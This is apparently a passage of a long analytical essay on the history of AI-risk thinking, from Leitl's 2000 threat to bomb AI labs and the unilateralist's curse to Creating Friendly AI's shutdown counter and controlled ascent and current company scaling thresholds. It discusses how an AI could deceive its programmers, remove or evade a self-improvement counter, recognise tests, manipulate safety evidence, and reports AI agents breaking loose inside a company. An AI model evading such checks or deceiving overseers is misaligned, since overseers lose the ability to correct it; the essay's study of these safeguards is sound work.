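Leitl defended his threat by arguing that if he was wrong, some researchers "who wouldn't listen" would be dead, whereas if they were wrong, everyone would be dead, on inhabited planets across millions of light years. On 1 October Yudkowsky replied that only the Earth was at stake, because if one little planet could cause that much damage, another would already have destroyed ours. He also thought Leitl had left out part of the harm he would cause if he was wrong. Bombing a team that would have succeeded might leave the world to be wiped out by grey goo, runaway self-replicating machines that a friendly AI might have prevented.

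The comparison is easy to write down. Let p be the chance that the project would destroy a humanity that would otherwise survive, and g the chance that it would save a humanity that would otherwise die. If a strike kills n researchers and N people are alive, it saves lives on average when

p − g > n/N

With a hundred researchers and six billion people, n/N is one in 60 million. Leitl's version omits g, so it would justify bombing any laboratory with more than a one in 60 million chance of ending the world, and a frightened person can find that much danger almost anywhere. Once g is included, the researchers' deaths still hardly affect the result. It depends on whether the project is more likely to destroy the world than to save it, which is what the two men disagreed about.

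Yudkowsky's second reply, which did not depend on these odds, was that if Leitl may kill people because he fears their technology, so may everyone else. Under that rule, activists who destroyed genetically modified crops would be at fault only for not bombing Monsanto's headquarters. Anyone who thought AI safer than uploading could kill the people working on uploads. Yudkowsky would have the right to kill Leitl immediately, since Leitl might slow AI down in favour of nanotechnology. He asked whether a world that followed this rule would handle new technologies better than a nonviolent one.

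Leitl stood by his position and accepted that the rule applied to him too, saying that he had once worked in an animal research facility and had judged the risk worth taking. He considered killing by mistake regrettable but unavoidable. He said that whoever was in a position to decide should be really sure, avoid haste, and get a second, third and fourth opinion, while remembering that waiting too long is also a decision. He exempted crops because even the worst accident with them would fall far short of Armageddon. This exemption does little to limit the licence, because the crop activists would apply their own estimate of the danger, not his.

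Leitl looked for a better option than bombing, and wanted self-sufficient space habitats to be a priority. But like den Otter, he thought distance would not protect anyone from a superintelligence, so prevention was the only option he saw for AI.

### How sure the bomber would have to be

On 2 October Hal Finney listed four conditions for an attempt to evolve a self-improving AI to end in human extinction: the method must produce an AI, the AI must not get stuck as it improves itself, it must want to wipe out humans, and it must succeed. Finney thought each was doubtful. A smarter brain is also more complicated, and complexity might grow faster than intelligence until the AI could no longer see how to improve itself. An unfriendly AI might find people useful, and a hostile one would start with physical handicaps.

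If each of the four steps has a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the danger is one in sixteen. At 80% each, it is 41%. Both figures are far larger than one in 60 million, so the list alone does not defeat Leitl's arithmetic. The first two doubts also don't help to decide between p and g, because an AI that never works, or stops improving early, cannot save anyone either. The other two matter more because they separate an AI that destroys the world from one that does not. Finney's best point was that people who imagine one future in detail forget how many others are possible, and that you have to be "awfully sure of yourself" to take a final action based on one of them.

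Finney added a fifth assumption, that extinction would be bad. He suggested that, seen from far enough away, the replacement of humans by a more aware and curious intelligence might not be entirely evil. Samantha Atkins answered that humans already are a curious, exploring and intelligent form of life, and that to end humanity instead of transforming it was "as bad as it gets". J. R. Molloy, another list member, disputed the bottleneck, arguing that a smarter brain should also be better at seeing how to improve itself. He wanted experiments in place of assumptions, but the dispute was over whether those experiments were safe to run.

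The same day Brian Atkins, a director of SIAI, told Leitl that the argument was pointless. He said that no "Turing Police" existed to control AI research and that he saw none developing. Leitl's replies were milder than his threat. He wrote that perhaps there should be such a police, but that he was no good at politics and did not expect the danger to become relevant for two or three decades. He said the logic had driven him to a position he "formerly wouldn't dream to hold". He asked SIAI to check again that it would end up with what it meant to build, especially if it used evolutionary algorithms. Brian Atkins said that SIAI had no plans to use them.

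Yudkowsky replied with the evidence he expected his engineers to have. Before "the Big One", they would have watched how the AI's goals worked in practice and whether it twisted their suggestions. The AI would have given sensible, friendly answers in cases nobody had specified, and would have changed its own philosophy or design at least once without help and stayed friendly. If it had become clearly more altruistic than its programmers, and smarter about what altruism is, "then why not go for it?" This is a proper readiness test, stricter than the one he had offered den Otter in March, but the builders themselves would set it, judge the result and act on it.

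By 4 October Leitl wanted to agree to disagree. He conceded that his own field, molecular circuitry, would help people build the AI he feared, but said uploading would be impossible without it. In one message he described his proposal as "culling of the most dangerous branches" of research by legislative and executive power, for a limited time. Samantha Atkins replied the next day. She doubted that anyone could say when the dangerous time would end, and thought that culling without popular consent was itself dangerous. Leitl also proposed identifying brilliant but disturbed people early and locking them up. Atkins answered that sane people make disastrous decisions too.

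Hanson in effect questioned whether the launch would be a single decision. On 9 October, Leitl wrote that if AIs grew slowly, it would make sense for them to return people's kindness, but if they grew fast, people were just raw material. He recommended caution until somebody knew which would happen. Hanson found it hard to argue against caution but expected slow growth. If he was right, people and AIs would deal with one another repeatedly, and by Yudkowsky's own reasoning, voting and laws are suited to repeated dealings.

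### The most optimistic engineer

Samantha Atkins had worried about teams with bad intentions. Three Oxford philosophers, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), showed in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that having several teams is a problem even if all of them mean well. Suppose any member of a group can take a step that affects everybody, and each member honestly estimates the step's value and acts if the estimate is positive. Some estimates will be too high and some too low, and because a single positive estimate is enough for the step to happen, the most optimistic member decides for the whole group.

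In their model the step has a true value V\*, and each estimate is V\* plus a random error. If V\* is negative, each member has some chance p of wrongly judging it positive. (This p is a chance of error, unlike the p in Leitl's comparison.) The chance that at least one of N members makes the mistake is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose it is the wrong moment to launch, but each of five independent teams able to do so has a 10% chance of thinking it is the right one. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9^5, or 59%, so the chance of a mistaken launch is 41%. With ten teams, it is 65%.

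| Each team's chance of error | 1 team | 5 teams | 10 teams | 20 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 89% | 99% |

For ten teams to pose no more danger than one team with a 10% chance of error, each would have to cut its own chance of error to about 1%. Benevolence does not reduce the danger, because the model already assumes that nobody is selfish. Yudkowsky said he would trust a typical engineer, but under the rule, the engineer who is most easily satisfied makes the decision.

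The calculation also undermines the idea of "a single decision, made only once", because only a decision to launch is made once. A team that decides against launching can reconsider later, and so can all the others. If each of five teams reviews the question every year, with an independent 2% chance of mistakenly deciding to launch each time, the chance of a mistaken launch within ten years is 64%.

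Real teams would not be independent, because they read the same papers and might make the same errors. If their errors coincided completely, five teams would be no more dangerous than one, so the 41% is nearer to a worst case for a 10% error rate. Better tests of the kind Yudkowsky described would lower the error rate, but competition might raise it by leading teams to skip the tests.

The curse also counts against Leitl's position. Bostrom and his co-authors point out that it works in reverse when any one member of a group can block something good, as each permanent member of the UN Security Council can with a veto. If ten parties can bomb a laboratory, and each has an independent 10% chance of mistaking a good project for a fatal one, a good project has about a 65% chance of being bombed. This supports Yudkowsky's second reply, since letting anyone strike leaves the decision to whichever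 armed person is most frightened.

### What it costs to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies, the most obvious of which is to talk. Sandberg (2012) had already discussed this in *Unilateralist*, on the Extropians' successor list. He explained that perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions and share information will come to agree, but that this works less well in practice. Talking takes time, the parties may not know who the others are, and well-informed people often still disagree. Sharing information can also be dangerous, because an AI team that showed its rivals enough to convince them might also show them how to build the AI.

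A second remedy needs no communication. Before acting, each member estimates the step's probable value on the assumption that everyone else has considered it and decided against it. Sensible bidders at auctions make a similar adjustment, since the winner is usually the person who most overestimated the prize. In one worked example, the true values of possible steps vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors in people's estimates are equally large. If only one person can act, that person should go ahead on any positive estimate. If two can, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and if four can, at least 1. But everyone has to know roughly how many others there are and how wrong people tend to be, and according to the paper, real people can seldom do the calculation. An engineer who is sure of his design is also unlikely to lower his estimate because strangers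 may have decided against it.

The last remedy restricts what people do without changing their opinions. Even a rule that only the tallest member may decide would work, because height is unrelated to optimism. For the five teams, it would cut the chance of a mistaken launch from 41% back to 10%. "Trust the engineer" would also work if everyone had agreed on the engineer beforehand, but it fails because the engineer is whoever goes first.

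A majority vote does much better. If the five teams' errors are independent, the chance that three or more are wrong is about 0.9%. Requiring unanimity would make a mistaken launch even less likely, but it would give each team a veto, and at the same error rate a good launch would have a 41% chance of being blocked.

Voting raises the question of who votes. If only teams able to launch take part, the vote leaves out those who stopped building because they thought it too dangerous, so it leans towards launching. It also leaves out the billions of people who would live with the result. But a team that intends to launch regardless of the vote arguably has no claim to take part. Existing laws avoid some of these quarrels, but national laws only shift the problem from teams to countries, since the most permissive country then decides for all. In one encouraging precedent, American microbiologists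 agreed in 1974 to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety, and the moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines the following February.

Restraint can also do harm, because lone dissenters have often been right. Bostrom and his co-authors admit that it is "not at all clear" that their principle would have improved history, and cite Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a LessWrong post, goes further and argues that people are already too deferential and that the principle would slow progress generally. This is persuasive for most of life, and Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, explains why. A researcher can safely advance a doubtful drug candidate, because years of trials follow to catch the bad ones. No later trial would catch a mistaken AI launch, and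 Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, weakly regulated fields and new technologies, all of which he takes to include future AI.

### Yudkowsky's airstrikes

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for six months. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought it asked for too little. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023), published in TIME on 29 March, called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. States would shut down the large clusters of graphics processors (GPUs) used to train AI, track every GPU sold, and lower the permitted computing power over time. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear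 war.

In 2000 Yudkowsky had told Leitl that there should be "no more talk of nuclear threats". The two positions differ, though. Leitl wrote about what he personally would do to a facility that convinced him, while Yudkowsky wanted an alliance of states to act under a rule announced in advance, against large clusters of chips, which intelligence services can look for. Leitl would use a nuclear bomb on a laboratory with its researchers inside. Yudkowsky meant conventional weapons and a building, and later explained that the nuclear risk he had in mind was retaliation by the other side. Leitl wanted to get through a dangerous period that he thought would be limited, whereas Yudkowsky set no end date and wrote that making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years.

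Leitl and Yudkowsky differ less if we consider Leitl's message of 29 September, where the bomb enforces a universal moratorium. Both would then use force to maintain a ban, and both would accept some deaths, including mistaken ones, to prevent everyone from dying. Neither treats the builders' confidence as permission. A reply to *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* on the Effective Altruism Forum identified another similarity. Supporters had called Yudkowsky's plan a treaty with teeth, but treaties normally bind the countries that sign them, and he would also strike countries that had not signed.

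Yudkowsky's estimate of the odds had changed most. In 2000 he thought a well-meaning team had a fair chance of saving a world that was otherwise likely to die, so g was large. By 2023, according to Will Henshall's profile in TIME, he put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity at 99%. With p near one and g near zero, the comparison he had rejected when Leitl made it favours a strike. He also has less reason to trust the builders' word. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) complain in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and that the company gave only a partial account at the end of July. He kept his second reply to Leitl by distinguishing lawful force from private violence, so that an alliance acting under a published rule does not license an individual to use a bomb.

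Critics mostly disputed how likely the danger was. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that he wanted people to fear a hypothetical danger more than the nuclear war his remedy could cause. One commenter on LessWrong put the risk from AI at about 1% and feared that a ban would delay life extension by decades, leading to hundreds of millions of deaths or more. Another replied that 1% of eight billion people is 80 million, enough to justify several decades of safety research. Both comments are reasonable, and they show how much the case for force depends on a probability that nobody can measure. An alliance makes it less likely that one frightened government will decide alone, but it does not correct an estimate that all its members share.

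Strategists have since studied such threats without assuming a ban. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a standoff in which each great power deters the others from a dangerous bid for superintelligence by threatening to sabotage it. The threats escalate from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, and finally strikes on data centres or their power plants. The paper favours improving cyberattacks so that states can avoid such strikes. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), this kind of deterrence would require red lines that other states can see and check, and leaders who would carry out their threats. AI projects would also have to be secure enough to keep their work from terrorists, but not so secure that rival states couldn't watch and sabotage them, and it is hard to see how anyone would keep security at that level on purpose.

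An attacker may also want to launch first rather than prevent a launch. *A former Obama official is now talking about bombing Chinese data centers* (Mark, 2026) reposts a news item about a report by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security. The report discusses sabotage by a country that is losing the race to human-level AI. Such a strike would give that country time to launch its own AI first, and Leitl's argument does not support that.

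All these plans depend on having a physical target to strike. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that firing missiles at a data centre could start a nuclear war, and that better algorithms and hardware will eventually allow AI to advance without big data centres. Enforcement would then have to cover the small installations and networks of home computers that Leitl had wanted to outlaw, and airstrikes are of little use against those.

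## The tests in Creating Friendly AI for letting an AI improve itself (2001)

In November 2000, a month after the argument with Leitl, Brian Atkins joked on the Extropians list about SIAI's "bunker and small arsenal of weapons". Another member, Spike Jones, replied that nanotechnologists such as Drexler and Merkle described safeguards whenever they spoke in public. He asked what SIAI's equivalent was, and whether anyone could hit an off switch if something went wrong. Atkins answered that SIAI had no current plans for an off switch and meant to reduce all possible risks before hitting the "on switch". He thought SIAI was better placed than the nanotechnologists because it had "perfect control over the initial conditions" and could run simulations. The simulations are a doubtful advantage, because a complete simulation of a self-improving program requires running the program itself, which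 means switching it on.

Atkins also promised a paper on safety. The following April, *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (Yudkowsky, 2001) announced a draft of what became *Creating Friendly AI*. Yudkowsky had planned a short addition to his AI design, but after eight months it was more than twice as long as the rest of the design. He proposed a schedule of safeguards instead of a single switch, with each safeguard due before the AI acquires a particular ability. He also proposed a brake in case a takeoff begins before the schedule is complete.

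### Safeguards that must come before abilities

An AI that regards its present goals as final has a reason to protect them, since it is less likely to achieve them if they are changed. Yudkowsky therefore wanted an AI to have what he called external reference semantics before it could resist changes to its goals, or even think of resisting. The AI would treat its goals as guesses about something outside itself, each with a probability. It would also believe that its programmers usually know the right answer, and would treat what they type as evidence, as one treats a thermometer reading as evidence of the temperature. A correction would then help the AI do what it was already trying to do.

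The AI also has to learn that the evidence can be faulty. In one of his lessons, a programmer types "You have been Fierndly", corrects the spelling, and explains that the error was a slip of the fingers. The AI learns from this to distinguish what the programmer meant from what the programmer typed. Later lessons use mistakes in the programmer's thinking, beginning with plain errors of fact.

Once the AI makes decisions that depend on why the programmers say what they say, it needs "shaper/anchor semantics", a model of the principles and influences behind their moral statements. This model lets it notice when a programmer's instruction contradicts the programmer's own principles. Before it can have a damaging philosophical crisis, it needs "causal validity semantics", the ability to consider that its whole goal system might be the product of a mistake and to treat this as a reason for repairs.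 Yudkowsky wanted all three in place, and the last one tested, by the time an AI had any real general intelligence.

How far ahead a project should work depended on who was building the AI. SIAI, which intended to cause a takeoff, would stay two or more steps ahead and give the AI as much friendliness as a mind of its intelligence could usefully represent. A company that seriously expected its AI to surpass humans could stay one step ahead and teach only the tenth of the content that provides nine-tenths of the benefit. Yudkowsky conceded that no business wants its data-mining software to argue with the chief executive about layoffs.

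The schedule is sensible, but it requires someone to predict each ability before it appears, and Yudkowsky gave no test for whether an AI is about to form the idea of protecting its goals. An AI that formed the idea before it had the matching safeguard would have a reason not to mention it. Working two steps ahead leaves some room for such a surprise, but a company working one step ahead has much less.

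### The Bayesian Boundary

Corrections work only as long as they tell the AI something new. By Bayes' rule, an AI that hears a statement E should revise its belief in a hypothesis H as follows:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

If the AI was already certain that the programmers would say E, then P(E | H) and P(E) both equal 1, and hearing the statement doesn't change the probability it assigns to H. Yudkowsky used the term "Bayesian Boundary" for the point at which an AI can anticipate everything its programmers might say. An AI could cross it without being omniscient, because it would only have to track the few hundred or few thousand "chunks" that, in his view, make up a high-level description of a human mind.

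Beyond the boundary, a friendly AI would carry out any request the programmers would have made for valid reasons, without waiting for them to make it. But knowing all their answers in advance does not help if the AI turns those answers into goals incorrectly. An AI with only external reference semantics cannot represent that kind of fault, so the programmers have to add the other structures before the boundary, while they can still change the AI from outside.

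Most of the AI's precautionary rules would also lapse at that stage, because they guard against mistakes it could no longer make. A young AI might wrongly think it had got that far, so Yudkowsky included a rule to wait and be sure. He thought a modest margin would be enough, because an AI would not share the human bias towards overrating oneself. That was a prediction about a design nobody had built, and the programmers would have trouble checking it, because an AI would stop asking them questions whether it could anticipate their objections or only thought it could. They could write down their answers first and compare them with the AI's predictions, but this would test what the AI knows about them, not whether it acts on that knowledge.

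### Controlled ascent

If a takeoff became possible before all this was ready, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to hold off while the programmers caught up, which he called a "controlled ascent". A year earlier he had told den Otter that no AI would stick to a pause. He now thought a temporary pause was possible, as long as the AI agreed that it needed more guidance and had not crossed the Bayesian Boundary. He thought a permanent delay, or a series of delays that the AI attributed to "loss of nerve", would probably be impossible to justify to any AI, friendly or not. The idea of waiting through a controlled ascent made him "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous".

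The simplest version does not need the AI's agreement. Creating Friendly AI gives the example of a primitive system like Eurisko that makes about 1,000 improvements to itself on an average day. A counter adds them up, and a programmer presses a button to reset it after checking the system and finding nothing wrong. If the count reaches 50,000, the system stops improving itself and alerts the team. The counter checks the total after every improvement, because a fast machine could go "a very, very long way in an hour". The team could still take a two-week holiday, since an ordinary system would make only about 14,000 improvements in that time. Nearly every alarm would be false, but Yudkowsky thought that programmers would want to watch any sudden jump.

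This works only while the AI understands too little of its own code to interfere. A somewhat smarter AI might delete the counter, mistaking it for a bug, or notice that something had shut it down for eight hours and conclude that this was bad. Yudkowsky wanted an AI at that stage to have its own goal of limiting unsupervised improvement. An AI that wants to be friendly values self-improvement because it expects to become friendlier. The programmers would teach it that too much improvement without outside guidance could have the opposite effect. In his illustration, further growth is normally worth +1,000 to the AI, but its value falls to −100 after 50,000 unchecked improvements and to −10,000 after 51,000. Earlier improvements keep their value, so the AI has no reason to undo them.

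For an AI of middling intelligence, he combined the goal with ordinary code:

| Unchecked improvements | What happens | What has to work |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | The programmers get an early notice | Ordinary code |
| 50,000 | The AI stops improving itself and calls them | The AI's own goal |
| 51,000 | The AI saves its state and shuts itself down | The AI's own goal |
| 51,050 | Emergency code shuts it down | Code the AI has not removed |

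The programmers could keep the emergency code secret, but only if a more mature AI that found it would agree that its younger self had needed it. Otherwise the discovery would turn the AI and its makers into adversaries.

Yudkowsky admitted that a counter would miss a takeoff made of a few very good improvements, or one that ended within the first 50,000 improvements. It can also miss steady growth. If the number of daily improvements grows by 10% a week and the programmers press the button every evening, the brake will not engage for more than nine months. By then, the system will be improving itself about fifty times as fast as at the start. The counter is therefore better at detecting absent programmers than at detecting growth. Yudkowsky called it a makeshift, but one that takes so little effort that every self-improving system should have it.

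### Who gives the go-ahead

A controlled ascent ends when the programmers decide that they have caught up. Ideally, they would have reached what Yudkowsky called absolute supersaturation, where nothing they could do would make the AI significantly more likely to be friendly, and no feasible test could be expected to find a remaining catastrophic error. By then, the AI could run any test they might think of, and they would need its help to run the tests themselves. They could only talk with it about morality as the Singularity accelerated.

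A team could believe it had reached this state because the AI had no errors left or because the team had run out of ideas, and it would have trouble telling which. The AI also runs the final tests on itself.

Elsewhere in the book, Yudkowsky wrote that a Friendly AI should be less likely to go wrong than an uploaded human who had raised himself to superintelligence. If it was not obviously that safe, launching it today instead of tomorrow should add little risk compared with that day's danger from nanowar, biological warfare or somebody else's unfriendly AI. This is the rule implicit in his quarrel with den Otter, applied one day at a time. If the other dangers amount to 5% a year, a day's delay carries a risk of about 0.014%. A team whose AI is almost certain to turn out well should launch once another day's work would add less than 0.014 percentage points to its chances. For a team with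 a 30% chance of success, the threshold is 0.004 percentage points. No team could estimate the value of a day's work that precisely, and the people making the estimate would be the ones who wanted to launch.

The programmers might also have to decide in secret. Yudkowsky thought a team might be able to proceed in public if people had got used to the idea of the Singularity. Otherwise, a team that found itself in the middle of a takeoff should telephone SIAI's "Friendship Evangelist", an adviser to other projects whom SIAI hoped to hire one day. The Evangelist should then tell nobody else, not even Yudkowsky. So the programmers would decide with advice from at most one outsider, whereas even Leitl had wanted a second, third and fourth opinion before anyone used his bomb.

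### How long to wait

In his chapter on policy, Yudkowsky warned that people who flee one existential risk may run into a larger one. They may reject a plan with a 20% risk in favour of one that supposedly has a 5% chance of avoiding all risk and a 95% chance of facing a 90% risk. The second plan has about an 86% chance (0.95 × 0.9) of ending in disaster. To avoid this mistake, he compared the timing of Friendly AI with that of each development that might come before or after it.

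He wanted AI before nanotechnology, because a friendly AI would do more to make nanotechnology safe than safe nanotechnology would do for AI. Let a be the chance that AI turns out well, n the chance of surviving nanotechnology without a friendly AI's help, and n′ the chance with its help. Humanity survives both with probability a × n′ if AI comes first and n × a if nanotechnology does. AI should therefore come first whenever n′ is greater than n, however small a is, so the argument does not depend on which technology is more dangerous. But it assumes that a is the same in either order. If n is 50%, n′ is 100% and a is 30%, AI first gives a 30% chance of survival and nanotechnology first gives 15%. If the extra years before AI raised a above 60%, nanotechnology first would be better.

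Yudkowsky thought that extra years would make things worse, because improving computers would steadily lower the intelligence needed to build an AI. In his view, if AI comes early, the cleverest researchers will build it, and they are the most likely to get friendliness right. Later, brute force can replace insight, until "any good hacker" can build an AI, or one arises by accident. Friendliness gets no easier in the meantime, because it depends on understanding. This is a good argument against delaying research on friendliness. It is a weaker argument for an early launch, because researchers can keep improving their understanding while they hold back the AI.

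Yudkowsky was at first less worried about a careless rival. He expected friendliness to take at most a tenth as much programming as the rest of the AI, so a careful team would not fall far behind. With enormous computing power, however, a team could evolve an AI instead of designing it. Most of the work would then go into making it friendly, and a team that skipped that work would win. He thought humanity might then survive ten leading projects, "but not a hundred". If each project has a 3% chance of cheating, the chance that none does is 74% with ten projects and 5% with a hundred. Because of the risk from rivals, he also wanted any controlled ascent to be fast, and the smaller a team's lead, the faster it should be.

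Public approval would help AI overtake nanotechnology and might bring donations to nonprofit projects. Disapproval would slow AI but hardly affect computers, and a ban would leave the field to fringe groups and rogue states. Yudkowsky expected public misinformation to peak at the worst possible time. He also opposed government regulation. *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003) attacked both the book and SIAI's separate guidelines for that position, while Goertzel objected to the book's goal design. Yudkowsky concluded that the best time for a Friendly AI was "shortly after the first point where AI becomes computationally feasible". Den Otter had wanted to keep a finished AI in reserve, but on Yudkowsky's view, each year of waiting would leave more rivals able to build their own.

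### How much depends on an honest AI

The counter and the emergency shutdown are the only parts of the scheme that would work against a deceitful AI, and they work only while the AI is too limited to find them. After that, the scheme depends on what the AI reports about itself. The AI measures its own growth and need for guidance, and it is supposed to point out improvements that have built up in "hidden corners" of its code. The scheme therefore relies more on the AI's honesty as the AI gets better at deceiving people.

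Yudkowsky knew this and thought it unavoidable. He considered it hopeless to restrain an advanced AI against its will, and wrote, "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost." He is probably right about a superintelligence. But the programmers would then need a way to find out that the AI had stopped wanting to be Friendly while they could still act, and this is the weakest part of his scheme.

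Honesty is not enough either. Suppose an AI has learned an idea of friendliness that matches its programmers' in every case they have discussed but differs in others. It would stop at 50,000 improvements, answer every question truthfully and report that all was well. The programmers would have to think of a case where the two ideas differ, but the final test lets them stop when they can't think of any more cases.

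Yudkowsky soon stopped defending the scheme. He later called everything he had written up to 2002 "completely obsolete" on his website and described a plan for a formal theory of how a mind could precisely modify itself. But like the scheme, AI companies' safety policies now set out in advance which abilities or rates of improvement call for which safeguards.

### The thresholds companies use now

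Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Its threshold for automated AI research can be met in two ways. The first is for the company's models to become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI progress at double both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. The second way also requires that automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling and that further acceleration seems likely.

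Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding condition that doubling the researchers' productivity would not necessarily meet. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about where the research is heading.

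The question had been getting harder for the company for months. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that ruling out an earlier version of the threshold required judgments "more subjective than we would like". According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report of that month, its best task-based tests had stopped being informative by August because the models did too well on them. The report itself put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw an unredacted version, and Zinner reports that it calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures. No measure of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) therefore calls it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, but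 agrees that the catastrophic risk from its models at that date was low. Most of the METR and Anthropic researchers concerned leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold.

Yudkowsky's counter would have allowed a fiftyfold jump but would have registered it within one improvement. Anthropic's threshold is much lower, but the evidence arrives late, because a benchmark shows faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic admitted in its 2 November filing that it had previously identified such an acceleration only afterwards. Counting expected progress is a reasonable remedy, but it relies on forecasts, some of which Anthropic withheld from the public.

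The bigger difference is that improvement stopped when Yudkowsky's counter reached its limit, until a human had looked, whereas it continues with more supervision when Anthropic crosses its threshold. The company plans to do ambitious security research, log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for trouble, test its models' behaviour systematically, and write reports that at least one outside expert reviews. It recommends more for the industry as a whole, including a strong argument that even a malicious insider could not use the models to cause a catastrophe, but it does not promise to meet that standard alone.

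Earlier versions were stricter. The Centre for the Governance of AI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused, the ones with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now promises to delay only if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, or strong evidence that every close competitor can show it has contained the risk and Anthropic has yet to match them. In a close race with one careless rival, neither condition holds. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. Its reasoning is the same as that behind Yudkowsky's fast controlled ascent and has the same weakness, since the pause is shortest when rivals are closest and everyone is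 most likely to cut corners.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability stays unreleased until the company has sufficiently minimised the risks. At "Critical", the safeguards must also cover development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. For self-improvement, a model reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research agent, or if it helps produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. In May, OpenAI (2026) said that this framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. A critique, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objects that OpenAI never defines which safeguards would be good enough at the Critical level. It adds that outside evaluators tested GPT-5.5's biological and cyber capabilities but not its capacity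 for self-improvement. OpenAI's promise to stop means little if OpenAI, which would lose by stopping, is the only one to judge when the promise applies.

The companies also face Yudkowsky's problem of an AI that helps to test itself. Anthropic's policy warns that once AI does much of the research behind a risk assessment, it might have manipulated the evidence, so the evidence has to meet a very high standard. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, Claude already reviews the company's assessment of whether its models are misaligned. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. METR's access is an improvement on a telephone call to the Friendship Evangelist, because METR can publish its disagreement. Earlier in the year, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February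 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. But METR cannot stop anything, and Anthropic can redact non-public information from what METR publishes.

Anthropic has begun to treat the speed of research as a question for governments, and plans to publish a policy framework on it by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, argues that the risk depends on how developers build AI and whether they are willing, or required, to hold a model back. He rejects the idea that building AI is a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. If he is right, time spent on safety can improve the odds, which would make waiting worthwhile.

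For now, Anthropic makes the decision internally. Under its policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve each risk report and the development plans that follow from it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, but need their approval only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' AI would pose anyway. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told the Guardian in December 2025 that humanity would have to decide by 2030 whether to let AI systems train themselves to become more powerful. Anthropic's policy could allow the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to make that decision for the company's own models.

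## Bostrom's calculation of how much delay safety is worth (2003)

If time spent on safety can improve the odds of a good launch, a team needs to know how much delay a given improvement is worth. Yudkowsky and den Otter had weighed the benefits of delay against the people who would die in the meantime and the catastrophes that might happen before launch. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, added the people who would never exist because humanity settled space later than it could have. He concluded that their number, though enormous, gives almost no reason to hurry.

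### The lives lost in a second

Stars shine whether or not anyone uses the light, so each year that humanity stays on Earth wastes energy that could have supported people. Bostrom estimated this waste for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains our own, which he took to have about 10^13 stars. With advanced nanotechnology, a civilisation could use each star to power computers that perform 10^42 operations a second. A human brain performs perhaps 10^17, so the number of simulated people who could live at the same time is

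10^13 × 10^42 / 10^17 = 10^38

If a population of 10^38 people each live for a century, a century's delay loses 10^38 lives. A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so the loss is about 3 × 10^28 lives a second. Bostrom rounds this up to "about" 10^29 and later writes "more than" 10^29, but 10^29 is already about three times too high.

For readers who doubt that a simulation can be a person, he also gives an estimate that assumes ten billion biological humans around each star, or 10^23 in all. That comes to 3 × 10^13 lives a second, so his "over ten trillion" is correct. He mentions a third estimate of 10^46 lives a century, based on the growth of entropy, but sets it aside because no known technology comes close to using all that energy.

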